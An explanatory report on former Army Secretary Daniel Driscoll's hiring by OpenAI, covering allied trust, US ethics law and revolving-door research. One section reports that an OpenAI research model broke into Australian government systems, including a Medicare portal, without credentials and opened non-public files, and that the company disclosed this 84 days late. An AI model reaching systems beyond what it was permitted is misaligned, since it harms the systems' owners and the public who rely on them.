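The US government could also interfere with the supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the inner workings of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, but another administration could write a new one. More recently, Hegseth's orders against Anthropic showed how quickly a quarrel in Washington can affect an AI company's customers. An ally that disagreed with the president over trade or Ukraine might wonder whether it would keep its access.

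Ukraine has relied on an American company throughout the war, using SpaceX's Starlink for satellite internet. In October, Defense One reported experts' warnings that the American space industry would suffer because of a Starlink outage in Ukraine. Other countries presumably noticed the outage too.

Allies can protect themselves by using more than one supplier, and they seem to be doing so. ENISA and CERT-EU did not rely on OpenAI alone for their review. Dylan Browne, who runs the NATO agency, said that its experience with the models would help it "evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions", which suggests that the agency has not made up its mind. If Driscoll's job is to turn trials into lasting arrangements, NATO is an obvious place to start.

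### The Medicare breach

The biggest obstacle to trust is that one of OpenAI's AI models broke into the government systems of Australia, a US ally, on June 18, 2026, and the company did not tell the Australian government until September 10, 84 days later.

The model reached four systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reports by the Guardian and TechCrunch and on OpenAI's own account. One was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Without an account or password, the model found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page. It opened public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according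 to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, about two months after it happened, while reviewing older training and testing activity following a separate incident in July. It then waited more than three weeks to tell Australia because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account. The company has since accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

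The warning came in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Altman had met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier that month. Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

Australian officials were slow as well. They read the email on September 11, told the country's cyber-intelligence agency on September 15 and first contacted OpenAI for details on September 22. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. The same publication's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

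The breach raises doubts about whether OpenAI notices when its models misbehave and whether it tells the people affected, the two things an agency most needs from a company whose tools search its networks for weaknesses. It is not evidence that Daybreak is unsafe, because the model was a research system and not part of Daybreak. It even supports part of OpenAI's case, since a hostile hacker could presumably have found the same hole.

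So far the breach does not seem to have driven allies away. Ukraine accepted OpenAI's help in the same week Australia disclosed the breach, and NATO staff were building agents with Daybreak six weeks later. These allies may have judged that attackers using AI were the greater danger. Driscoll could still make it easier to sell to allied governments by persuading OpenAI to promise them that it will report any future breach to a named official within days.

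## What does US ethics law let him do for OpenAI?

US law lets Driscoll take the job, but it limits whom he may contact in the government. Until September 2, 2027, he may not ask anyone at the Pentagon for anything on OpenAI's behalf, or help a foreign government influence a US government decision. For another year, he may not lobby the Pentagon's generals and political appointees. He may still teach OpenAI's staff how the Army buys software, advise allied ministries on using AI, and lobby Congress.

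The main statute, 18 U.S.C. § 207, forbids certain activities on an employer's behalf but does not prevent anyone from accepting a job, according to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics rules in the executive branch.

| Rule | What Driscoll may not do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Section 207(a)(1) | Contact any federal agency about a specific contract or case he worked on | For life |
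| Section 207(a)(2) | Do the same for contracts or cases under his authority in his last year | September 2, 2028 |
| Section 207(c) | Ask his former departments for any official action | September 2, 2027 |
| Section 207(f) | Help a foreign government influence a US decision | September 2, 2027 |
| Section 1045 | Lobby senior Pentagon officials, or other senior officials about Pentagon business | September 2, 2028 |
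| Procurement Integrity Act | Take pay from a company after personally awarding it more than $10 million | One year after the award |

These dates run from September 2, 2026, his last full day in office. They would be a day later if he formally left on September 3.

### Contracts and cases from his time in office

The main statute is section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. Violating it is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the violation is wilful. The latest amendment listed by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal law, was in 2018 and only removed a paragraph about a health-care board.

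The lifetime ban prohibits Driscoll from trying to influence a federal agency or court on someone else's behalf about any "particular matter" in which he took part personally and substantially as an official. A particular matter here is a specific contract, case or decision that already involved an identifiable company or person when he worked on it.

Suppose he helped choose a company to build a prototype of the Army's new battlefield network. He could never contact the government about that agreement on OpenAI's behalf, even if OpenAI joined it years later as a subcontractor. A new contract for a different product would usually count as a new matter, which the lifetime ban does not cover. The ban does not cover general policy either, so it would not stop him from citing his own directive on commercial software in a sales meeting once his other restrictions had expired.

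No Army contract with OpenAI from his time in office is publicly known, so the lifetime ban may not affect his new job much. The two-year ban is wider and covers any specific matter that he knows or should know was pending under his authority in his last year, even if he never worked on it. Because he ran the whole Army, that includes nearly every Army contract, dispute and investigation open at any time after early September 2025.

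### The cooling-off period, and his second job at ATF

Section 207(c) sets a one-year cooling-off period for senior officials, during which they may not contact their former department to seek official action for someone else. Unlike the lifetime ban, it covers new business and general policy. It also applies to contact with department employees of any rank.

For Driscoll the department is the entire Pentagon, including the Navy and the Air Force. Most senior officials get narrower treatment, because the ethics rules divide the Pentagon into separate parts. An Army general who retires after two years at the Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has to avoid only that agency and the Army, according to a U.S. Army handout. But the statute denies this advantage to officials on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top political appointees. The Army Secretary is at level II, the second-highest.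 (A stricter two-year ban, which also covers top appointees in every other department, applies within the Pentagon only to the Secretary of Defense.)

The ban probably extends to the Department of Justice because Driscoll was also acting director of its firearms bureau, ATF, a role Nitzberg (2026) mentioned in *Former Trump Army secretary lands new job at tech company*. The cooling-off period covers every department in which an official served during the last year before leaving senior office, and Driscoll ran ATF until April 30, 2026, four months before he left the Army. His acting status probably makes no difference, since the statute treats an official on loan to another agency as an employee of both.

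Because of his rank, the law again would not treat the Justice Department's parts as separate agencies, so the ban would cover the whole department, including the FBI. The statute counts the year from the end of senior service, which for Driscoll was in September, though a lawyer might argue that it should count from April 30. He also can never contact the government on someone else's behalf about specific ATF cases he personally took part in. None of this should matter much to OpenAI unless it wants his help selling to federal law enforcement.

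### Working with foreign governments

Section 207(f) is the strictest rule for Driscoll because his new job focuses on allies. For one year, a former senior official may not represent, aid or advise a foreign government with the intent to influence members of Congress or a decision by any US department or agency. The ban applies even to unpaid help and to work behind the scenes, which most of section 207 allows.

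Driscoll may still advise a foreign government about its own decisions. He could help the Polish defence ministry work out where AI would save its staff time, or recommend OpenAI's products. But he could not help the ministry draft a letter asking the US government to approve a purchase.

How the rule applies to state-owned companies is less clear. The Office of Government Ethics has generally not counted a foreign company as a foreign government unless it performs the functions of one. The rule would therefore cover an Abu Dhabi government office but probably not Abu Dhabi's oil company. It probably does not cover NATO either, because NATO is an international organisation, not a foreign government. But the ordinary cooling-off period would still apply if Driscoll wanted to approach the Pentagon on NATO's behalf during his first year. The Secretary of State could lift that restriction by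 certifying in advance that the work served American interests.

Driscoll's negotiations over Ukraine between November 2025 and February 2026 could also limit his work for OpenAI. Section 207(b) applies to officials who took part in trade or treaty negotiations in their last year in office. For a year after leaving, they may not use confidential information from those talks to advise anyone about them while they continue. The rule covers only treaties that need the Senate's consent, and it is unclear whether a peace agreement would be one. It would be cautious for him not to use what he learned in the talks to advise OpenAI or its Ukrainian partners.

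### Lobbying the Pentagon

Section 1045 of the 2018 defence authorization act also bans three- and four-star generals and admirals from lobbying the Pentagon for two years after they leave, and lower-ranking generals and admirals for one year. The same periods apply to civilians of equivalent rank.

The law does not name the Army Secretary, but it almost certainly covers him. *New Post-Employment Restrictions for Certain DoD Officials* (DeLacy, 2018) places civilians at level III of the Executive Schedule and above in the group restricted for two years, and Driscoll was at level II. The Department of Defense's instruction on the rule, *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), excludes civilians whose basic pay is below 86.5 percent of the level II rate, but Driscoll earned the full rate.

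Section 1045's lobbying ban lasts longer than the cooling-off period but covers fewer officials. It bars him from lobbying officials such as generals, admirals and political appointees, but not colonels or career civil servants. From September 2, 2027, he could therefore ask a colonel to try an OpenAI product, but he would have to wait another year to ask the colonel's general.

The rule also has many exceptions. A former official may submit a bid in response to a public notice, answer an official's question in writing, or ask for a meeting without arguing for anything. He may discuss technical work if an existing contract requires him to discuss it. These exceptions do not override section 207, so most will be of little use to Driscoll at the Pentagon in his first year.

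Lawyers have disagreed about whether former officials may help with lobbying behind the scenes. Inside Political Law (2018), a law firm's blog, read section 1045 as forbidding them to help others prepare to lobby the Pentagon. The Pentagon's later instruction is narrower. It allows a former official to help a colleague prepare to lobby a general, but not to lobby a senior official outside the Pentagon about a Pentagon contract.

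Section 1045 has no penalty and no enforcement process of its own. The Pentagon's inspector general can receive complaints, and officials could in theory take a violation into account when they award a contract.

### When OpenAI may pay him

Former officials may generally work where they like. The main exception is the Procurement Integrity Act, which forbids an official to accept pay from a contractor for one year after certain decisions, such as personally awarding it a contract worth more than $10 million. The ban also covers officials who run a large contract or help choose who wins it. It applies to prototype agreements made through "other transactions", which Driscoll favoured, because the law treats them as ordinary purchases for this purpose.

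There is no evidence that the ban applies to him, and an Army Secretary rarely awards individual contracts himself. The same act forbids him to disclose competitors' bids or the government's confidential evaluations of them before a contract is awarded, which limits what he can tell OpenAI.

Section 847 of the 2008 defence authorization act requires some senior officials who expect pay from a Pentagon contractor within two years of leaving to first ask a Pentagon ethics lawyer which restrictions apply to them. The lawyer has 30 days to reply in writing. The Department of Defense added this requirement to its purchasing rules in the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2009), and a contractor that knowingly pays such a person without checking whether the lawyer has given an opinion risks penalties.

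Driscoll probably had to ask for an ethics opinion. The duty applies to officials of his rank who took part personally and substantially in a purchase worth more than $10 million, as an Army Secretary very likely would have. He had enough time to ask, since OpenAI announced the job 61 days after he left. The Pentagon has to keep these opinions on file but does not routinely publish them. No ethics opinion for Driscoll or recusal connected with OpenAI is public.

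### Job talks while he was in office

If Driscoll and OpenAI began negotiating before September 2, while he was still an official, the 2012 STOCK Act required him to notify his ethics office within three business days and to stay out of matters that would create a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. A separate criminal law, section 208 of title 18, bars an official from taking part in a particular matter that affects the finances of a company with which he is negotiating a job.

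His July directive on commercial software would attract attention if he and OpenAI were already negotiating when he signed it. Signing it probably would not have broken section 208, because the directive set policy for software companies of every kind. A decision about a particular OpenAI product during negotiations would have been much more serious.

Driscoll's final financial disclosure, a public document, could help narrow down when he accepted OpenAI's offer. Senior officials must file one within 30 days of leaving, which for Driscoll meant by early October, though extensions can add up to 90 days. Officials must list any agreement for future employment, so the OpenAI job should appear if he had accepted it by the time he left. Talks that had not yet produced an agreement would not appear.

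Driscoll's first disclosure, the *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2025) he signed that January, shows no connection with OpenAI. It lists income from a healthcare staffing company, the Republican National Committee, Trump's transition team and his own consulting firm, In Witness Advisory. The firm's only named client was Per Aspera Policy, a policy research organisation. Driscoll said the firm would be inactive while he was in office, but he could presumably revive it now.

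### What he promised the Senate

Driscoll's ethics agreement dealt with the interests he brought into office. The Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Nomination of Mr. Daniel P. Driscoll to be Secretary of the Army* (2026) is the printed record of his January 2025 hearing. In it, he told senators that the agreement and existing rules would bar him for one year from specific matters involving a former client, unless an ethics official allowed him to take part. He also agreed to disclose any conflicts of interest and to stay out of decisions they affected.

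Driscoll's agreement letter does not seem to be easily available. A comparable letter from another Army appointee in 2025, on file with the U.S. Office of Government Ethics, includes commitments to attend an ethics briefing and to certify compliance within 90 days of confirmation. Those commitments concern holding office and would not restrict a later job at OpenAI.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator who has campaigned against the revolving door, pressed him for more at the hearing. When she described 700 cases in which the top 20 Pentagon contractors had hired former high-ranking officials and asked whether he thought this was a problem, Driscoll said he did.

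But when Warren asked in writing for specific promises, he made none. She asked whether he would refuse to work for or take pay from defence contractors for four years after leaving, and whether he would avoid lobbying the Pentagon, including behind the scenes, for the same period. He answered both questions by saying he would follow the existing rules, which he called "appropriate and sufficient to protect the public interest".

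Driscoll therefore broke no promise to the Senate by taking the OpenAI job. Because OpenAI is a Pentagon contractor, it would have violated the first pledge Warren proposed, had he made it. His two positions are hard to reconcile, because the existing rules had allowed the hiring he agreed was a problem.

### Four cases

Suppose an Army general invites Driscoll to explain a new version of ChatGPT. If he hopes to persuade the Army to buy, test or adopt it, he may not go before September 2, 2027. He also could not sit silently while a colleague presented, because the ban covers appearances as well as communications. Section 207 exempts purely scientific or technical information shared under a procedure the Army approves, but a sales presentation would not qualify. For the year after September 2027, section 1045 would still bar him from lobbying a general. He could praise OpenAI's products at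 a large public conference at any time, even with generals in the audience, if the Pentagon was not a sponsor and many attendees came from outside government.

Coaching OpenAI's sales team for the same meeting is largely legal. Driscoll may review the slides and explain who makes the decision, what worries that person and which arguments are likely to work. He must not pass on classified information or protected bidding information. The team should not present its message as coming from him, because an ethics regulation treats a message he sends through someone else as his own if he intends the official to know it came from him. Under Inside Political Law's broader reading, section 1045 could forbid some of this coaching until September 2028. OpenAI will probably rely on the Pentagon's narrower reading, since the Pentagon is the customer.

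Until September 2027, calling a Navy official is as legally risky for Driscoll as calling the Army. After that, he could approach a Navy captain about new business, but he would have to wait another year before lobbying an admiral.

Driscoll's cooling-off period does not cover the White House, so he could call an official there tomorrow about national AI policy. But section 1045 bars him from lobbying the vice president or anyone who works in the Executive Office of the President about OpenAI's Pentagon contract until September 2028. He may tell his friend Vance over dinner that the government should use more AI, but he may not ask Vance to help OpenAI win a Pentagon contract. Under the Pentagon's instruction, a policy does not become a Pentagon matter just because the Pentagon would benefit from it, which gives him fairly wide latitude.

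An allied ministry might need a US export licence for a system that includes OpenAI's technology. Until September 2027, Driscoll may not call the Commerce or State Department for the ministry, edit its application or suggest whom it should approach. He could help OpenAI with its own application, because neither department is one of his former employers. But if he discussed the application with both OpenAI and the ministry, he might be aiding a foreign government, whatever his contract said. OpenAI would be wise to keep him out of export approvals for the first year. If the approval also needed the Pentagon's agreement, he would have to stay away from officials there in any case.

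### What the rules leave open

Driscoll's biggest opening is Congress, which he may lobby for OpenAI immediately, even about the Army's budget, as long as he doesn't help a foreign government influence members of Congress, which Section 207 prohibits. He might not have to register as a lobbyist, because federal law generally requires registration only for people who make more than one lobbying contact for a client and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over a three-month period.

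In his first term, President Trump imposed a tougher standard by requiring appointees to pledge not to lobby their old agencies for five years, though he released them from the pledge as he left office in January 2021. When he returned in 2025, he cancelled President Biden's pledge and does not appear to have replaced it. Driscoll therefore seems to be subject only to the statutes and their regulations.

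The law also does little to address the appearance of a conflict. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that the role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns.

There are proposals both to tighten and to loosen these rules. Warren has introduced a bill, the Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-Corruption Act, that would stop giant contractors from hiring senior Pentagon officials for four years. It might not have covered OpenAI, whose known military revenue is small, and it never became law. Any version still pending would lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that studied four of the Pentagon's ethics rules at Congress's request, found section 1045 overly broad and the most problematic of the four. If Congress narrowed that section, Driscoll could be free to lobby generals before September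 2028.

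## Do such hires distort government decisions?

Some hires of former officials do distort government decisions, but no public evidence shows that Driscoll's has. At least one senior Pentagon procurement official has traded favours for a job, and share prices suggest that investors expect companies to profit from hiring former officials. The most plausible worry about Driscoll is that he will give OpenAI access to officials that its rivals lack.

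In Washington, the "revolving door" means the movement of people between government agencies and the companies those agencies buy from or regulate. Complaints about it tend to combine three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that officials favour a company while in office because they hope to work there. Proving this would require showing that the official had the job in mind before making the decision and treated the company better than its competitors. The best-known case is that of Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's acting head of purchasing. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) reports that she agreed to an inflated price in a deal to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing and gave the company confidential information about a competitor, in return for a generous job offer. Boeing fired two executives over the affair.

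Some also claim that former officials win access that rivals lack, because old colleagues return their calls or they know what an agency will want next. Records of who met whom would help show this, as would a comparison between companies that made such hires and similar companies that did not. But a company may also do better after hiring a former official because its proposals have improved.

The last claim is that the government comes to share a company's view of what is safe or needed. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule or asking for a favour. The evidence would be officials repeating a company's position in official documents without testing it, or dropping an objection after company briefings although the facts have not changed. Even that would be inconclusive, since the company might be right.

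### How many officials make the move

The best counts come from GAO, which matched Pentagon personnel records with tax data to see where former officials went. *Defense Contracting* (2008) found that 52 large contractors employed 2,435 recently departed generals, admirals, senior civilians and purchasing officials in 2006. Seven companies employed about 65 percent of them. From a sample of job histories, GAO estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts their former agency or command was responsible for, and at least nine on contracts they had once overseen.

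GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) covers only 14 contractors, so its totals are not comparable with other counts. Of the 100,660 senior and purchasing officials who left the Pentagon from 2014 through 2019, 1,718 (about 1.7 percent) worked for one of the 14 in 2019. Only 102 of those 1,718, or about 6 percent, had held senior posts, 75 of them as generals or admirals, so people of Driscoll's rank were a very small share of these hires.

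Neither count shows that anyone did anything wrong. GAO did not design its 2008 work to find violations, and the contractors gave reasons for the assignments in the sample. GAO knew of only a handful of reported cases from the previous decade, but this is weak evidence that violations are rare, because the Pentagon's inspector general told GAO that the office did not track the number of alleged or confirmed violations.

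In one of those cases, a product manager in the Pentagon's digital service looked for work at Amazon and elsewhere while working on a very large cloud-computing contract. The official failed to disclose the job talks with Amazon and made false statements about them, conduct that GAO dates to 2017. The Justice Department declined to prosecute. The inspector general found that the official was dishonest about the talks, which does not prove that the official biased the contract in Amazon's favor.

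Companies do not keep good track of these employees. Ten contractors told GAO they employed 816 such people in 2019, but GAO found 1,149 at the same ten. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog that wants stricter rules, warned in *Brass Parachutes* that counts based on public sources are too low because they rely largely on what companies and individuals choose to report. The same applies to any list of OpenAI's hires.

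GAO's two counts covered only companies with more than $500 million a year in Pentagon contracts, so OpenAI would not have qualified for either. In 2021, GAO found that weapons makers employed nearly all the former officials, with 315 at Raytheon alone, while five suppliers of mostly commercial goods and services employed at most 88 in total. OpenAI sells a commercial product, so its interest in former Pentagon officials is unusual for such a supplier. But a company that puts AI on classified networks has much more to learn about how an army works than one that delivers parcels or medicines.

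### What a former official is worth to a company

Economists have tried to measure the value of these hires by watching share prices. If investors expect a hire to bring in profits, the company's share price should rise on the news by more than the overall market's movement that day would predict.

Luechinger and Moser applied this test to Pentagon posts that need Senate confirmation, including Army Secretary, from the presidency of George H. W. Bush to that of Barack Obama. They found 85 announcements of listed companies hiring people who had recently held such posts. On average, the company's shares rose 0.79 percent more than expected on the day of the announcement and 1.05 percent more over two days. For a company worth $50 billion, 0.79 percent is almost $400 million, far more than any adviser's salary. The gains tended to be larger when the former official joined the board. Luechinger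 and Moser found no effect when they ran the same test on placebo events.

The result is suggestive, but it was statistically weaker than Luechinger and Moser's result for the opposite move, from company executive to Pentagon official. More importantly, a share price reflects what investors expect, not what the government later did. Investors would value influence, but also someone who could tell engineers what the Army needs. Luechinger and Moser reasonably read the gains as a sign that conflicts of interest matter, but honest expertise could explain the same gains. Nobody can repeat the test for Driscoll, because OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange.

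Other research that Luechinger and Moser summarise comes closer to separating the effect of connections from that of ability. Goldman, Rocholl and So studied new directors of large American companies from 1996 to 2000. Shares rose when a company chose someone who had held high political office, but not when the same company chose a comparable person without political connections. They later found that companies with former politicians on their boards had greater growth in government contracts after the political landscape changed. This is the most direct evidence here that connections affect purchasing, but it does not show that the government overpaid or got a worse product.

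Not every study finds an effect. Fisman and colleagues examined companies with ties to Dick Cheney, the vice president who had previously run the oil-services company Halliburton. Important news about Cheney, including news about his health, did not significantly move the companies' share prices. The researchers concluded that American institutions were strong enough to keep conflicts of interest in check, but they studied only one man's connections, so the result may not apply to other people.

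Houston and Ferris (2015), in *Does the revolving door swing both ways?*, found that companies that hired former politicians later beat the market over the long term, while companies whose managers entered politics did not. The companies' success may have led to the hires, since thriving companies probably find it easier to recruit well-known people.

Newer work has concentrated on people entering government. *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, by Koch, Luechinger and Moser, combined share prices with betting markets on who would join Biden's cabinet and Trump's first-term cabinet. Shares rose strongly for companies whose executives or directors were nominated, and fell modestly for companies whose candidates narrowly missed out. This method improves on the older one because it accounts for how far investors had already guessed the outcome, but it does not measure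 what a departing official is worth to a new employer. No study of this kind seems to cover AI companies, so the evidence on them comes mostly from journalists.

### OpenAI's other hires from government

Burke (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* that OpenAI has hired more than a dozen people with national security experience in government since early 2024, and argues that the company turned their connections into Pentagon contracts. The list of names is useful, but the argument relies heavily on the order of events, and Burke dates the Anduril partnership six months too late.

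The most senior recruit before Driscoll was Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star general who ran both the NSA and Cyber Command until February 2024. He joined OpenAI's board and its new safety and security committee that June. The company said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors", according to Fortune's *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). That is plausible, since foreign intelligence services would presumably like to steal OpenAI's models. Mark Warner, the Democrat who then led the Senate Intelligence Committee, called him a "huge get" in Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*. Cyber Command is a known OpenAI customer, but no public evidence connects Nakasone to its contract.

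His appointment drew much angrier criticism than Driscoll's has. Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's secrets in 2013, wrote "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products", as Roytburg (2024) reported. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of military spending, called the appointment an example of the revolving door and feared that it would make the military use of AI seem normal. Much of the criticism was about surveillance, because of the NSA's record of spying on Americans. That concern does not apply to Driscoll, who never ran an intelligence agency.

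Katrina Mulligan is a closer precedent, since she was chief of staff to the previous Army Secretary. Burke reports that she joined OpenAI in February 2024, a month after the company dropped its general ban on military use, and that her work includes structuring agreements with the Pentagon. Before joining OpenAI, she was also deputy to the Pentagon official who oversees special operations, according to the Aspen Security Forum. At a conference in June 2025, she argued that developing AI safely and responsibly "means we have to partner with government", according to The Washington Times (2025).

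Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, became one of the main public defenders of OpenAI's classified-network agreement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that she defended the company's decision to accept the Pentagon's wording on lawful uses. People who worry about the revolving door usually expect the reverse, that the government will adopt the company's view.

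Alexis Bonnell promoted new technology to federal agencies for Google, then became the first chief information officer of the Air Force Research Laboratory, and now manages OpenAI's partnerships with public bodies such as the national laboratories, according to DefenseScoop's *Former AFRL CIO, director of digital capabilities joins OpenAI*. At the laboratory she helped launch NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot that staff built with open-source tools and volunteer effort. It gave military staff an alternative to buying ChatGPT, so launching it seems an unlikely way to please a future employer.

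Sasha Baker, who leads national security policy at OpenAI, once advised Senator Elizabeth Warren, who pressed Driscoll about the revolving door at his confirmation hearing.

The February agreement is the best test so far of whether such hires win business. Burke reports that it came together under Joseph Larson, the former Pentagon AI official who runs OpenAI's government work, after the Pentagon contacted him as its talks with Anthropic were failing. But Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the New Yorker, "I called Sam [Altman, OpenAI's chief executive], and he was willing to jump," as quoted by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya.

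Both accounts could be true, and in both the Pentagon approached OpenAI. Larson's past may have made it easier for officials to call the company, and he would have known what they needed. But the Pentagon had an obvious reason to call OpenAI regardless of who worked there, because Anthropic had refused its terms and the Pentagon needed a replacement within days. According to Fortune (2026), Baker and Mulligan also spoke about the Pentagon at an OpenAI staff meeting while the deal was taking shape. That shows they had a role inside the company, but it doesn't show what they could obtain from their old department.

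OpenAI's competitors recruit from similar places. Bonnell had worked for Google, as had Connie LaRossa, a former Pentagon legislative director who later joined OpenAI. Anthropic chose Steve Sloss, a former Palantir employee, to pitch its models to American intelligence agencies, according to Poulson. Hiring from a contractor brings some of the same contacts without raising questions about what the person did in office. There seems to be no public count of the former officials each AI company has hired, so OpenAI may have hired more than the others, or reporters may just have looked harder at it.

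### Reactions to Driscoll's appointment

Gwanhoo Lee of American University, who made the main conflict-of-interest criticism of Driscoll's hire, also told Rogelberg that OpenAI was continuing a trend of hiring senior officials "to strengthen their relationship with the government" and its business with government agencies. This is a convincing description of a commercial strategy, but it is not an accusation that Driscoll or OpenAI has done anything improper.

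No watchdog group or member of Congress appears to have publicly objected to the hire by early December. OpenAI announced it the day before the midterm elections, which may have limited criticism. Groups such as POGO would probably object, since they have long called the existing restrictions "woefully inadequate", but that criticism is of the rules in general.

There is also a good case for hiring people like Driscoll. GAO, which has examined the risks for decades, accepts that contractors gain knowledge and skills and that the Pentagon finds it easier to communicate with them. OpenAI gave a similar reason, saying that Driscoll would help its teams understand what security institutions need.

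A supplier that doesn't understand its customer can be dangerous. Suppose OpenAI's engineers test a model that summarises intelligence reports, and assume that an analyst will have an hour to check each summary. A tired officer on a night shift may have two minutes. The model might pass all the company's tests and still mislead the officer, because nobody at the company knew how the work was done. Someone with military experience could tell the engineers to test the model under those conditions, or advise the company not to sell it for that purpose.

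That argument is stronger for hiring soldiers in general than for hiring an Army Secretary. A major who has run a night shift in an operations centre would know more about the tired officer than Driscoll does. A secretary knows more about how the Pentagon sets budgets, who can approve a new system and which objections usually stop one. This knowledge is useful and legitimate, but it is much closer to the advantage that worries critics.

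Defenders of the revolving door also point out that fewer people from business would serve in government if they could not go back afterwards. Driscoll came from finance. A longer wait before joining a contractor might be a reasonable compromise, because former officials lose contacts faster than they lose their understanding of how an army works. The drawback in AI is that advice about what the technology can do for an army goes out of date quickly.

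### What Driscoll's case shows so far

There is no evidence that Driscoll favoured OpenAI while he was in office, and nobody has found a contract decision he made involving the company. A military service's civilian head can have a direct say in a contract. James Roche, a former Northrop Grumman executive, was responsible as Secretary of the Air Force for choosing the winner of the F-35 fighter competition, and Northrop Grumman was a main partner in the winning team.

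The short gap between Driscoll's two jobs is a reason to ask questions, but it is not by itself evidence of a favour. His official calendar or emails could provide such evidence if they showed early talks about a job.

Privileged access is more likely, although Driscoll has been at OpenAI for a month at most and is not publicly known to have obtained a meeting or contract for the company. The share-price studies suggest that companies usually gain something from hires like this. But an average from 85 other hires probably overstates what he can do at the Pentagon in his first year, because he left after a long fight with Hegseth, many of the generals he worked with have gone, and ethics law bars him from approaching the Pentagon for OpenAI until September 2027.

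His access to allied governments may be worth more. He can talk to a foreign defence ministry about its purchases now, and few smaller AI companies could send a former US Army Secretary to do the same. An allied contract that OpenAI won without open competition after he had advised the ministry would be a warning sign, although the ministry might have chosen OpenAI because its models were better.

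Driscoll wanted the Army to buy commercial technology well before OpenAI announced his job, so the company may have hired him because he already shared its view. His appointment could still strengthen that view among allies who take his advice as independent.

Former officials do not all think alike, however. Brad Carson, who was under secretary of the Army under Obama, told The Intercept in March that he was "not confident in the language at all" in OpenAI's Pentagon contract. (He is hardly neutral, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.)

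A government background also does not guarantee that officials will listen. Dean Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI plan before joining OpenAI. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he predicted the administration would end up discouraging the use of Chinese AI models by making it legally risky. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, asked whether Ball was arguing for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve a company instead of the public. Ball replied that he had not been recommending the policy. Michael, who had turned to OpenAI for help in February, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot".

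## What does OpenAI stand to gain from him?

OpenAI's most likely gain from hiring Driscoll is easier access to allied governments. His friendship with Vice President Vance could also help in Washington, where officials have shown they can interrupt access to a new AI model, but nobody has reported that he has used the friendship for the company. He is unlikely to bring in much Pentagon business soon, because ethics law stops him from asking for it and he fell out with Pete Hegseth, who still runs the department.

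OpenAI said it hired Driscoll to work with allies and because he knows what security institutions need. Reporters and analysts have suggested that it also wants military sales and influence with the Trump administration. Driscoll could help with all four, though he is much better placed for some than for others.

### A Republican hire on the eve of a Democratic victory

OpenAI announced the hire the day before the midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Ashley Gold of Semafor reported that technology companies were recruiting Democrats, while OpenAI had chosen a Republican close to Vance. Gold argued that Trump's security officials will still have a say in model approvals for another two years.

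The contrast is fair for Driscoll but not for OpenAI's hiring as a whole. The company's first well-known recruit from Trump's circle in 2026 was Dean Ball, who had helped draft the White House's AI plan. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, described his hiring in June as a step taken ahead of OpenAI's initial public offering. Ball started on July 6 as a leader of Strategic Futures, a new unit, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026). The unit works on catastrophic risks, AI's effect on jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments, "particularly the U.S. Federal Government".

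Curi (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI added three people in September to work on state policy. Jessica Schumer, who covers the Northeast, was chief of staff at President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and later led Amazon's public policy work in New York. Her father, Chuck Schumer, leads the Democrats in the Senate. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who covers the Southeast, once worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House. Thomas MacLellan, a cybersecurity specialist, handles cyber defence policy for the states.

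OpenAI seems to choose people who will get on with the officials they deal with. It wants large states to adopt similar AI rules that become a national standard in practice, so it needs friends in both parties. By the same logic, Driscoll, a Republican who knows the vice president, is well placed to deal with an administration that will be in office until January 2029, whoever controls Congress.

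Other AI companies were hiring Democrats well before the election. In August, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (Dardari, 2026), written for the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, criticised the practice as a way to get everything from "lax regulations to lucrative contracts". The companies may have expected Congress to change hands, or simply wanted people with recent government experience.

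Driscoll may lobby Congress immediately, but the election made him less useful there. Adam Smith, who is now the obvious candidate to chair the House Armed Services Committee, told Driscoll in May that he was breaking the law on civilian harm.

### What officials can do to a new model

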